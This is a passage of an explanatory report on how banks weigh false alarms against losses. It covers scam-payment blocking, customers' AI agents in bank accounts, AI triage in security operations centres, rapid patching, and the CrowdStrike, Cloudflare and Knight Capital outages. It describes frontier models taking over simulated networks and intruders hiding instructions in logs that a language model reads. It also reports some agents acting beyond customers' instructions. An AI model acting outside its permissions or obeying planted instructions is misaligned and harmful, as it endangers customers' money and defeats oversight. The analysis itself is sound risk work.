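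Industry figures seem to show the opposite, with authorised scam losses rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Neopay's summary of the annual report from the trade body UK Finance. UK Finance says the results differ because Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment, while the industry counted them by the date the bank closed the claim. Romance and investment scams can take months or years to come to light, so recent ones are missing from the evaluation. Some fraud also moved to payments abroad, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, and losses from those scams rose by £39 million a year. The rule probably reduced the scams it covered, but it reduced fraud as a whole by less than the headline figure suggests.

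Banks do better at stopping payments made without the customer's consent. UK Finance (2026) reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of this fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. But this figure doesn't account for any legitimate payments they also refused, so a bank that blocked every payment would get a perfect score.

### The customers who get stopped by mistake

Frontier Economics asked payment firms about wrongly stopped payments, but the firms supplied no comparable data on how many payments they held, how long they held them or how many turned out to be honest. It concluded that the quantified benefits of the British rules probably exceeded the quantified costs in the first year. Since it couldn't estimate the scale of delays to honest payments, that comparison includes *L* but leaves out much of *C*.

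In interviews, firms said that stopping a business payment can disrupt payroll, a supply chain or a property purchase. A consumer organisation described a scam victim who could barely leave home and depended on online banking, which made an account freeze especially harmful. In another case, a bank cut off a customer's online banking after a £13 payment, though the evaluators warn that this may have been an isolated incident.

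Banks should need much better evidence to freeze an account than to block one payment from it, because a freeze does far more damage. Freezing an account is a form of containment, which means cutting off a compromised computer or account so that an intruder can't go further. It can stop a mule from passing on stolen money, but it also stops an honest customer from paying rent, buying food and receiving wages. If a wrong freeze costs €500 and a correct one would prevent a €1,000 loss, the threshold for freezing is a 33% chance of fraud, compared with 2% for blocking a single payment.

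Some evidence suggests the harm is limited. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against British financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful that the bank had stepped in. One firm said it had held more payments at first but resolved them faster over time and stopped fewer genuine ones. But these accounts come mostly from firms describing their own systems, and customers who lose a sale or a flat don't necessarily complain to an ombudsman. The FCA expects firms to record how many payments they delay, for how long and whether they complete them. Those records could settle the question if firms published them in a comparable form.

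### When the customer's software logs in

In 2026 banks began to face a new kind of honest but odd behaviour. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. But some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley, a bank named in the story, said it hadn't observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

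An agent like this can look like a thief. It logs in from an unfamiliar computer, perhaps at 3 a.m., and works through the pages faster than a person could. Suppose a bank used to see 100 logins a month that were clearly by software, and 60 of them were by thieves. A rule that blocked them all was right 60% of the time. If customers' agents then add 1,900 logins a month and the number by thieves stays the same, the rule is wrong 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, but one bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent.

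Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, according to the report, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent view an account but not move money. This makes the decision easier by reducing *L*, because if a bank mistakes a thief's agent for a customer's, the customer loses some privacy but no deposits. Robinhood also limits the possible loss by giving each trading agent a separate account, but it still lets the agent trade.

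Read-only access won't satisfy customers who want an agent to pay their bills. Breeden said in June that people still mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment too. If they succeed, even a perfect identity test won't always show whether a payment should be blocked. If a customer tells an agent to "refill my fridge" and it orders €600 of groceries, the agent and the permission are both genuine, but the customer may never have agreed to that payment. Breeden listed consent to multiple transactions, and liability for mistaken ones, among the biggest issues for regulators and industry standards.

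## How much faster does AI make a bank's defence against intruders?

An intruder who breaks into a bank employee's laptop may be able to move on to the systems that hold every customer's accounts, so the bank has to find and contain the intruder before that happens. AI seems to save security staff about a third of the time they spend on an alert, mostly by collecting evidence for them. Some software can also contain an intruder within seconds, but only if the bank lets it act without waiting for approval.

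### What happens to an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of a break-in. Detection software sends the team alerts, for example when a laptop contacts an internet address that criminals have used before. In a step called triage, a junior analyst closes each alert as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Large centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a tiny fraction turn out to be real break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026).

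To check the laptop, the analyst looks up the address's reputation with outside services, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, matches that machine to a device, and finds out whose it is. Each search depends on the result of the one before and usually needs a different program. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

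Waiting for approval can take longer than all of this. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) reports on a trial in which three financial institutions used fixed-rule automation to handle warnings about suspicious addresses and files.

| Average time per warning | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and publish the warning | 5 hours 49 minutes | 1 minute |
| Start the response | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
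| Finish the response and close the case | 10 minutes | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The last step became slower because a person had to approve each automated response, and the requests waited in a queue for about three hours. Without that wait, the whole process would have taken less than ten minutes with software that did little more than follow a checklist.

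### How long an intruder needs

Intruders' speed is the main argument for dropping that approval. In 2025, they took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to another one, according to the security company CrowdStrike. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a June note by IMF staff, cites this figure but mistakenly calls it a 65% reduction in a year. CrowdStrike (2026) reported a 65% increase in speed. The average time fell by about 40%, from 48 minutes in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*.

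CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, so it benefits if they look fast. Its 29-minute average also covers criminal break-ins across many industries, and an intruder might need longer in a well-defended bank. Even so, a bank that can respond in 29 minutes isn't safe, because the fastest intruder in 2025 needed 27 seconds, and in another case data theft began within four minutes. If a few slow intruders pull the average up, more than half take less than 29 minutes.

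### What changed in 2026

These figures predate a large improvement in what AI can do for attackers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic released it only to selected partners. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well, according to the BIS paper *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026).

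Both models took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system. Models released in late 2025 completed about a third of the attack on average. Anthropic said Mythos gained this ability from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, which suggests that other strong models will acquire it too.

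Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The lower estimate may be misleading because it is based on the amount of text a model has to process, and they report complete takeovers only by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

AI is well suited to attacks because each step quickly succeeds or fails, and the model can use the result to choose the next step. Defenders can use the same abilities to find intruders and repair weak points. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, argues that with enough coordination, AI could let defenders detect attacks and recover at machine speed. But they have to protect every system all the time, because an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think that cheaper tools may favour attackers even if both sides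 adopt them equally fast. Banks also have less time to install security updates, which the next section discusses.

### What AI saves the analysts

At the 2026 RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, engineers from the American auto lender Exeter Finance and the food company Tyson Foods presented an AI assistant for security staff. It cut the average time to detect a threat by 36% and the average time to respond by 22%, and false positives fell by 16 percentage points, according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). The assistant could summarise alerts, link them to evidence and draft messages, but it had read-only access and couldn't change anything on the network. When the teams asked the model to make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents.

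These numbers are hard to interpret because the article gives no starting times, number of alerts or comparison group. A 36% cut saves 18 minutes if detection used to take 50 minutes, and 18 hours if it used to take 50 hours. The article also doesn't describe or count the new incidents, and the engineers were judging their own project. It is odd that a summarising tool would shorten detection time, since other software has already raised the alert before the tool summarises it. Presumably the teams counted a threat as detected once an analyst had recognised it.

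A larger comparison gives a similar result. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, with a control group. Three months after adoption, their average time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30% relative to the control group. This method removes trends that affected everybody, but organisations that buy an AI tool may also be hiring analysts or replacing old software. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

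Banstola and colleagues built a read-only assistant and offered it to experienced analysts at the university for four months. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time on each case. The estimate compares measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, and the heaviest users were presumably those who liked the tool. Analysts reused its output in their final report in more than 90% of cases. They found it easier to trust because it laid out the evidence as they would have, and later included a screenshot of each lookup.

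Commonwealth Bank in Australia reports bigger savings. Its staff run threat hunts, in which they search for signs of an attack without waiting for an alert. A hunt used to need a couple of days of preparation and now takes an AI agent about 30 minutes, according to iTnews' *CBA builds two AI agents to boost cyber defences*. A second agent gathers the background to alerts, and the bank credits AI with cutting its average detection time by a couple of hours. People still decide what to do about the findings. These figures come from a manager's conference talk. Most hunts find nothing that needs action, so saving days on them doesn't mean the bank catches intruders days earlier.

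These studies mostly measure how much faster analysts work, and none measures how much less damage intruders did. Analysts also use language models for jobs that hardly affect reaction time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts in which 31% of their 3,090 queries to GPT-4 were about understanding or writing computer commands and 22% were about writing or editing text.

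### Can a model close alerts by itself?

Automatically closing alerts is risky, even though it changes nothing on the network. Nobody may ever look at a closed alert again, and if the attack was real, the intruder carries on.

Tsegai and colleagues tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents could search the logs before closing or escalating each alert. Five standard designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. When their searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed the attack alert at least 88% of the time, although the agent may simply have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions increased the errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

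The researchers then split the work into three roles. One agent plans the search for evidence and makes a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a judge chooses between them or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, this design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and the published rates imply that it escalated only about 12 harmless alerts.

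The test was easier than it sounds, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten the redesigned agent, although someone would have had to know in advance which rules to pick. The failures of the standard designs are more informative because they happened on an easy test.

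Real queues also contain far fewer attacks. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, and the redesigned agent is as accurate as it was in the test. It would escalate nearly all ten attacks, along with about 120 harmless alerts. This would help analysts, who would have about 130 alerts to check instead of 10,000. But if every escalated alert automatically disconnected an employee's laptop, about 120 employees a day would be disconnected needlessly.

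### Where software already acts alone

People have long let some security software act without approval. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives antivirus software as an everyday example.

Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, turns this idea into a test. An automated action is "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt the organisation's work even if the warning behind it is wrong. For a warning about an internet address, the steps are:

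1. Discard the warning if the organisation's own rules show it to be a false positive.
2. Check whether existing tools already block the address.
3. If the address is on a list of those the organisation needs, send the warning to an analyst.
4. Search the records to find out whether anyone in the organisation has ever used the address. If nobody has, block it automatically.
5. Run further checks on the remaining addresses, and leave the doubtful ones to an analyst.

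In earlier pilot work, once false positives were removed, up to 99% of the remaining warnings could go straight to a block at the fourth step. A person stays on the loop, reviewing the overall results and undoing a block if someone later needs the address. Frick reports that this used analysts' time more efficiently than having them review every warning first. The method also doesn't need accurate predictions, because wrongly blocking an address that nobody uses does almost no harm.

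Containing an intruder who is already inside is harder, because it means interfering with a computer or account that somebody is using. In FF News' *ING on AI Advancing Cyber Automation*, Debbie Janeczek of the Dutch bank ING describes software that monitors behaviour on a device and can cut the device off from the network within seconds. Modern threats often require action before an analyst has looked at the alert, according to the article. It gives no figures for how often ING's tools isolate a device or how often they are wrong. SC Media has reported that some banks automate their response to certain alerts, but generally only to block or quarantine users.

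Most security teams seem cautious about going further. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, only 14% of professionals said they let AI act without human approval, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until its decisions became easier to explain (*How to evaluate AI vendors*). Some may not think of their antivirus software as AI, so the share who let some software act alone is probably much higher.

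### Which actions are easy to undo?

Frick's test suggests ranking actions by how much harm a mistake does and how easily the bank can reverse it.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert | An analyst may be misled | Go back to the evidence |
| Recommend a response | An analyst may approve a bad idea | Reject the recommendation |
| Isolate one laptop | One employee can't work normally | Reconnect the laptop |
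| Lock an account | A person, or every program that uses the account, stops working | Unlock it and redo any failed work |
| Cut off a payment system | Customers can't pay or receive money | Reconnect it and clear the backlog, though missed deadlines stay missed |

The order can change with the circumstances. Isolating the laptop of a trader who has to sell a falling position may cost the bank more than locking an intern's account. Closing an alert belongs much lower in the table than it first seems to, because the bank can reopen the case only if somebody notices the mistake.

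The threshold formula for payments needs one change to show when the bank should act before a person has looked. *L* is now the loss if the intruder gets through, but waiting for an analyst risks only part of it, because not every intruder gets through in that time. Let *q* be the chance that a real one does. If the analyst always reaches the right answer, *qL* takes the place of *L*, and acting at once is cheaper when:

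p > C / (C + qL)

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs a bank €200, an intruder who moves from it to other systems causes a loss of €1 million, and 30% of intruders do so before an analyst decides how to respond. The bank should isolate the laptop without waiting for the analyst if the probability of a real intrusion is above 0.07%. For a payment system, suppose wrongly cutting it off costs €5 million and an intruder would cause a loss of €20 million. If 30% of intruders cause that loss before an analyst decides, the threshold is 45%. The threshold rises to 93% if a member of staff with the authority to decide can respond so quickly that only 2% of intruders cause the loss. The bank then has little reason to let software cut off the system without human approval.

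These numbers are invented. With this laptop threshold, the bank would isolate a laptop for practically every alert, even though only one alert in a thousand (0.1%) came from a real attack in the earlier example. The formula goes wrong because it treats each laptop separately. One idle employee may cost €200, but if a faulty rule isolates every laptop in a call centre, customers can't report stolen cards. An action that is easy to reverse once can do serious harm when software repeats it. A bank could limit the software to, say, 20 laptops an hour and require a person's approval for any more.

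### Machine speed or a person's approval?

Adrian and colleagues want banks to respond at machine speed to machine-speed attacks. The engineers at the RSA Conference had a "no gate, no action" rule, which required an analyst to approve anything the assistant did in response to a threat. According to the ESRB, a bank can either accept that attackers have more time inside its systems or allow an immediate automated response that may interrupt its own business.

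The ranking resolves much of this disagreement. The IMF note also recommends strong human oversight, and machine-speed tools only "where appropriate", so it hardly supports letting software shut down payments. The engineers' rule came from experience with a language model, while the device software Janeczek describes has a much narrower job. Intruders can also hide instructions in the logs that a language model reads, a problem covered in a later section. A bank could let narrow, well-tested software isolate a few laptops within seconds and still keep its language model read-only.

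It is less clear whether a language model should ever isolate a laptop or lock an account by itself. The engineers' experience is a reason for caution, but without details of what went wrong, we can't tell whether the model, the instructions or the permissions were to blame. Tsegai and colleagues found that the same model missed either 40% or 3% of attack alerts, depending on how they organised its work. Before letting its model carry out these actions, a bank could have it recommend them for a few months and count how many recommendations analysts reject.

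The ranking helps least when the most disruptive action is also the most urgent. If an intruder has reached the system that sends payments, ten minutes of discussion may be too long, but a mistaken shutdown would affect every customer. The bank could prepare a smaller response, such as automatically holding large payments to new payees while staff decide what else to do. It can also slow intruders down by dividing its network beforehand into separately protected parts, as Adrian and colleagues recommend, so that access to one laptop doesn't give access to everything else. If an intruder then needs several hours to reach the payment system, staff have time to decide whether to shut it down.

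## What happens when a security update reaches every system at once?

The software that protects a bank needs frequent updates. Delaying an update leaves a publicly known flaw open to attackers, but installing a faulty one everywhere at once can disable all of the bank's computers. Software companies usually limit the risk from faulty updates by updating a few computers first. In the three outages described below, the faulty change went out through a faster process that skipped this step.

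### How long a bank has to install a fix

A security patch is an update that repairs a flaw in software. By custom, someone who finds a serious flaw tells the software's maker privately and often allows 90 days for a patch before publishing anything. After publication, attackers used to need time to turn the description into a working attack, so banks could test the patch before installing it.

The patch itself now helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after it to find the flaw. According to the ESRB, even ordinary AI models do this quickly and reliably, and the strongest can reportedly go from flaw to working attack in well under a day. The ESRB expects the gap between the first attack and widespread automated ones to shrink from weeks to hours. These figures describe what the models can do, not how long real attackers have taken on average. But they mean that attackers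 could have a working attack before a bank finishes testing the patch on a critical system.

Adrian and colleagues chart the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first confirmed use in a real attack, from 2018 to 2026. The average has fallen markedly. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has risen sharply, and no bank could have patched those in time. Part of the fall in the average may come from missing data. If the chart groups flaws by year of disclosure, it can't yet include a flaw disclosed in 2026 and first exploited in 2028, so the averages for recent years would be too low.

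An average is also a poor guide to how long a bank can wait to patch. Suppose attackers start using three flaws after one day, two days and 300 days. The average is 101 days, but a bank that patches everything within a week is still exposed to two of them.

### More flaws, more patches

AI has also increased the number of patches. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, developers of the web browser Firefox fixed about six times as many security flaws a month as before, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Across all software, they counted about seven newly published flaws a day with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between April 1 and May 18, 2026.

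AI is only part of the explanation, because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have grown too. The pace may drop once the models have worked through the backlog of old bugs. One flaw that Mythos found in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old.

Any one bank uses only some of this software, but the more patches it installs, the more likely it is to get a bad one. Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage. A bank that installs ten a month has a 5% chance of at least one such outage that month. If it installs 60, the chance is 26%, even though each patch is as safe as before.

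Banks usually assess each flaw separately, fix the worst ones first and leave the rest for later. The ESRB warns that this system could break down if many critical flaws appear at once. Delaying fixes for minor flaws is also risky, because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an intruder and can block what it finds. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released new detection rules, which describe the behaviour to look for, without these stages so that it could respond quickly to new attack techniques. A bank that had stayed a version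 behind still received the new rules straight away.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when engineers added a type of rule with 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because the early rules, and those used in testing, accepted anything in the 21st field.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule for its Falcon security software that required a particular value in the last of 21 input fields. The company's checking software passed the rule because it assumed Falcon would supply all 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the missing value. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error can crash the whole machine.

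CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The outage disrupted banks, airlines, media companies and hospitals. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion, but that figure covers every industry.

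Withdrawing the rule protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but losses continued because this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand. On July 29, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. When it fails, customers may be unable to reach a bank or broker that relies on it, even if the firm's own computers are working.

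A Cloudflare product uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the properties of a request that it considers. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that on November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate entries in this file, and the file then spread to every machine on the network. It grew from about 60 features to more than 200, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. This exceeded the software's fixed limit, and the software crashed.

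Engineers first suspected an attack, according to Plushcap's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. They eventually restored an earlier version of the file, and traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC. Full recovery came at 17:06, according to stas-in-ops (2025), a blog that summarised the company's post-mortem. Cloudflare (2025) later said the significant failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

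Cloudflare's older software didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of 0. Low scores indicate bots on Cloudflare's scale, so a website with a fixed rule to block low-scoring requests would have turned away people too. The software had used 0 in place of a missing result; the score didn't come from the model misjudging visitors.

The outage of December 5 began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server. React's developers had disclosed it that week and rated it 10 out of 10 for severity, according to TechInformed. To help block such attacks, Cloudflare increased how much of each request its firewall could hold for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. It made this change gradually.

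Engineers switched off an internal testing tool because it couldn't handle the larger size, as sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025) explains. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic. But the command to switch it off went through a system that changes settings on every machine within seconds, and the change triggered a seven-year-old bug in the older software. The failures began at 08:47 UTC and ended at 09:12, after engineers reversed the change. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to Cloudflare (2025).

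Cloudflare's firewall fix led to the December outage only indirectly. Cloudflare was careful with the fix itself, but a seemingly harmless change made alongside it caused the outage.

### Why this matters for automated defence

AI didn't write or approve any of these three changes. CrowdStrike describes its faulty rule as separate from its AI detection, and the bot detector only received a bad file. The accidents are still relevant because an automated defence needs new rules and data whenever attackers change their methods. Its operator wants to deliver these updates to every machine quickly, and a bad file does the same damage whether a person or a language model wrote it.

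If AI finds flaws and drafts fixes faster, companies will probably use fast update routes more often and have less time to check each change. Better automated testing could make up for some of the lost checking. CrowdStrike's tests never tried a specific value in the 21st field, a routine case that software can generate without AI. The company has since added such tests for every field.

### Staged release, rollback and spare systems

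In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of computers and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike now does this with its detection rules, and customers can choose when and where to install them. If it had sent the July rule to 1% of the affected devices first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Trying an update on a small group of computers first works well for faults that crash them almost immediately. But a four-hour trial would miss a fault that appears only when a bank closes its books at the end of the month. The first group also has to resemble the rest, because a trial on office laptops gives little evidence of how the update will affect the server that sends payments.

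Automatic rollback restores the previous version when errors rise, without waiting for an engineer to find the cause. In the November outage, this could have saved the time engineers spent suspecting an attack. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that by default provides gradual release, monitoring and automatic rollback for settings and data files, including the kinds involved in both outages.

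Rolling back an update has limits too. A computer that can't start may be unable to receive the old version, and undoing a security patch reopens the flaw it fixed. If the new version has already changed the format of payment records, the old one may not be able to read them.

A spare system can take over when the main one fails, unless the same update has broken both. To reduce this risk, a bank can update the spare some hours after the main system, once the update has run there without problems. Never patching the spare would also keep a bad update from breaking it, but would leave it an easy target for attackers. Running different software on the spare protects better against a shared fault, but the bank then has to maintain and patch two sets of software.

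### Is it worth waiting four hours?

Suppose a bank can install a patch on all its customer-facing servers now, or spend *T* hours testing it first. Let *f* be the chance that the patch is faulty, *F* the loss if a faulty patch reaches every server, and *s* the share of faults that testing would catch. Let *h* be the chance per hour that an attacker exploits the unpatched flaw, and *L* the loss if that happens. The expected losses are roughly:

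release at once: *fF*

wait: *hTL* + (1 − *s*)*fF*

Waiting to test the update is cheaper when *hTL* < *sfF*, that is, when the added risk of an attack costs less than the faults that testing would catch.

Suppose a bank's patch has a 0.5% chance of a fault that would cost €20 million, and tests catch 90% of faults. Each hour of delay carries a 0.1% chance of an attack that would cost €10 million. Releasing the patch at once has an expected cost of €100,000. Testing for four hours first adds €40,000 in expected attack losses but cuts expected fault losses to €10,000, for a total of €50,000. With these numbers, testing for up to nine hours costs no more than releasing at once.

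Changing a single input can reverse the answer:

| Input changed | Release at once | Wait four hours | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | €50,000 | Wait |
| Chance of attack is 1% an hour | €100,000 | €410,000 | Release |
| Only one patch in 1,000 is faulty | €20,000 | €42,000 | Release |
| Tests catch only 20% of faults | €100,000 | €120,000 | Release |
| A faulty patch costs only €2 million | €10,000 | €41,000 | Release |

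All these numbers are invented, and a bank would struggle to estimate some of them. The chance of an attack is the hardest to estimate because it can jump within hours when someone publishes a working method of attack. If a bank can quickly undo a faulty patch, the patch does less damage, as in the last row, so the bank can patch sooner.

The bank may be able to reduce the risk while it tests. If the chance of an attack is 1% an hour, but a temporary firewall rule would stop 90% of attacks, the expected cost of waiting falls back to €50,000. Cloudflare was trying to give its customers this kind of protection in December. But the firewall rule is also an urgent change, so it needs a staged release too.

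The example also leaves out other banks. If a faulty patch stops payments at one bank, many customers can use a card from another. They can't do that when the patch stops payments at every bank on the same morning, so the total harm is probably greater than the sum of the separate outages. A supplier that updates many banks therefore has more reason to release in stages than you would expect from looking at any one bank's figures.

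### Has hurried patching brought down a bank?

The ESRB expects that frequent, rapid patching of critical systems will make accidental outages more likely. Its example is the CrowdStrike outage, which Breeden also uses to show that patching can disrupt firms. The outage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty update was a detection rule, not a repair for a flaw, and the banks it hit hadn't hurried to install anything.

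Adrian and colleagues mention two failures closer to the centre of finance: the outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical problem in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023. They cite both as evidence that operational trouble can spread into core markets, not as cases of bad patching. Cloudflare's December outage better matches the danger the ESRB describes because it occurred during an urgent response to a new flaw, although it happened at a supplier.

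### What supervisors asked of banks in 2026

In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said British financial firms should be able to fix flaws faster, more often and at scale, using automation where appropriate while limiting the operational risks of doing so. They said their statement brought together existing messages and wasn't meant to add new expectations.

The European Central Bank made a more concrete request in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a July letter to the heads of the euro area's largest banks. It gave them until October 31 to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Banks were to patch faster while keeping their systems stable, starting with internet-facing systems, which have the highest *h* in the example above. The letter also called for regularly tested backups and recovery procedures, and suggested writing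 faster patching into contracts with technology suppliers. The central bank postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 to free up staff.

*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), published on July 31 by the EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities (the ESAs), was the most specific about automation. It suggests that firms look into automated patching for high-risk systems and aim to extend it to all others, including backups. Its suggested safeguards are clear criteria for which patches qualify, enough testing, monitoring, a release schedule, redundant systems and a way to roll back patches. The list is illustrative and adds no legal requirements. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, also urged firms to prepare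 for faster patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

None of the British or European documents sets a deadline in hours for installing a patch. That seems sensible, given how easily the answer in the example changes, but it leaves banks with conflicting demands to patch quickly and to test changes first. The ESRB notes that existing regulation slows patching by requiring banks to follow structured steps for testing and approving changes. More staff and better automated tests would ease the conflict, and in the letter Buch asks senior managers to check whether they have budgeted for enough of both.

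Supervisors are also considering what to do when a bank's systems fail anyway. Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal" (computers with nothing installed). One bank could also provide another's basic services during an outage, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. Breeden raised these ideas as questions, not as planned Bank of England rules.

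## Can the people watching stop an automated error in time?

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop an error in its automated trading and lost more than $460 million, even though senior staff could see a problem as soon as the market opened. Knight had used staged release and rollback, which are sensible precautions against a bad update. It installed new trading software a few servers at a time and removed it when something went wrong, but removing it made the problem worse.

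People can stop an automated error in time if the damage builds slowly or if automatic limits slow it down. Requiring a person to approve the action first is less reliable than it sounds. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares confirmed an order to sell $196 billion.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the accident in detail. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules and used no AI.

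The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. It was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's on-off flag. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight didn't require a second technician to check.

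At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept trading on customer orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades the firm's systems couldn't match to an order. That account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alarm, didn't display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

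Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, and new customer orders now switched it on there as well.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

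Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of diagnosis cost roughly $100 million at that average rate. Its final loss also depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares. Losses probably grew faster after the failed repair. If Knight spread orders evenly over its servers, the repair could have multiplied the rate of bad orders by eight. If this happened after 20 minutes (the order doesn't give the time) and losses rose in proportion, Knight would have lost about $2 million a minute before the repair and $17 million a minute after it.

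### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

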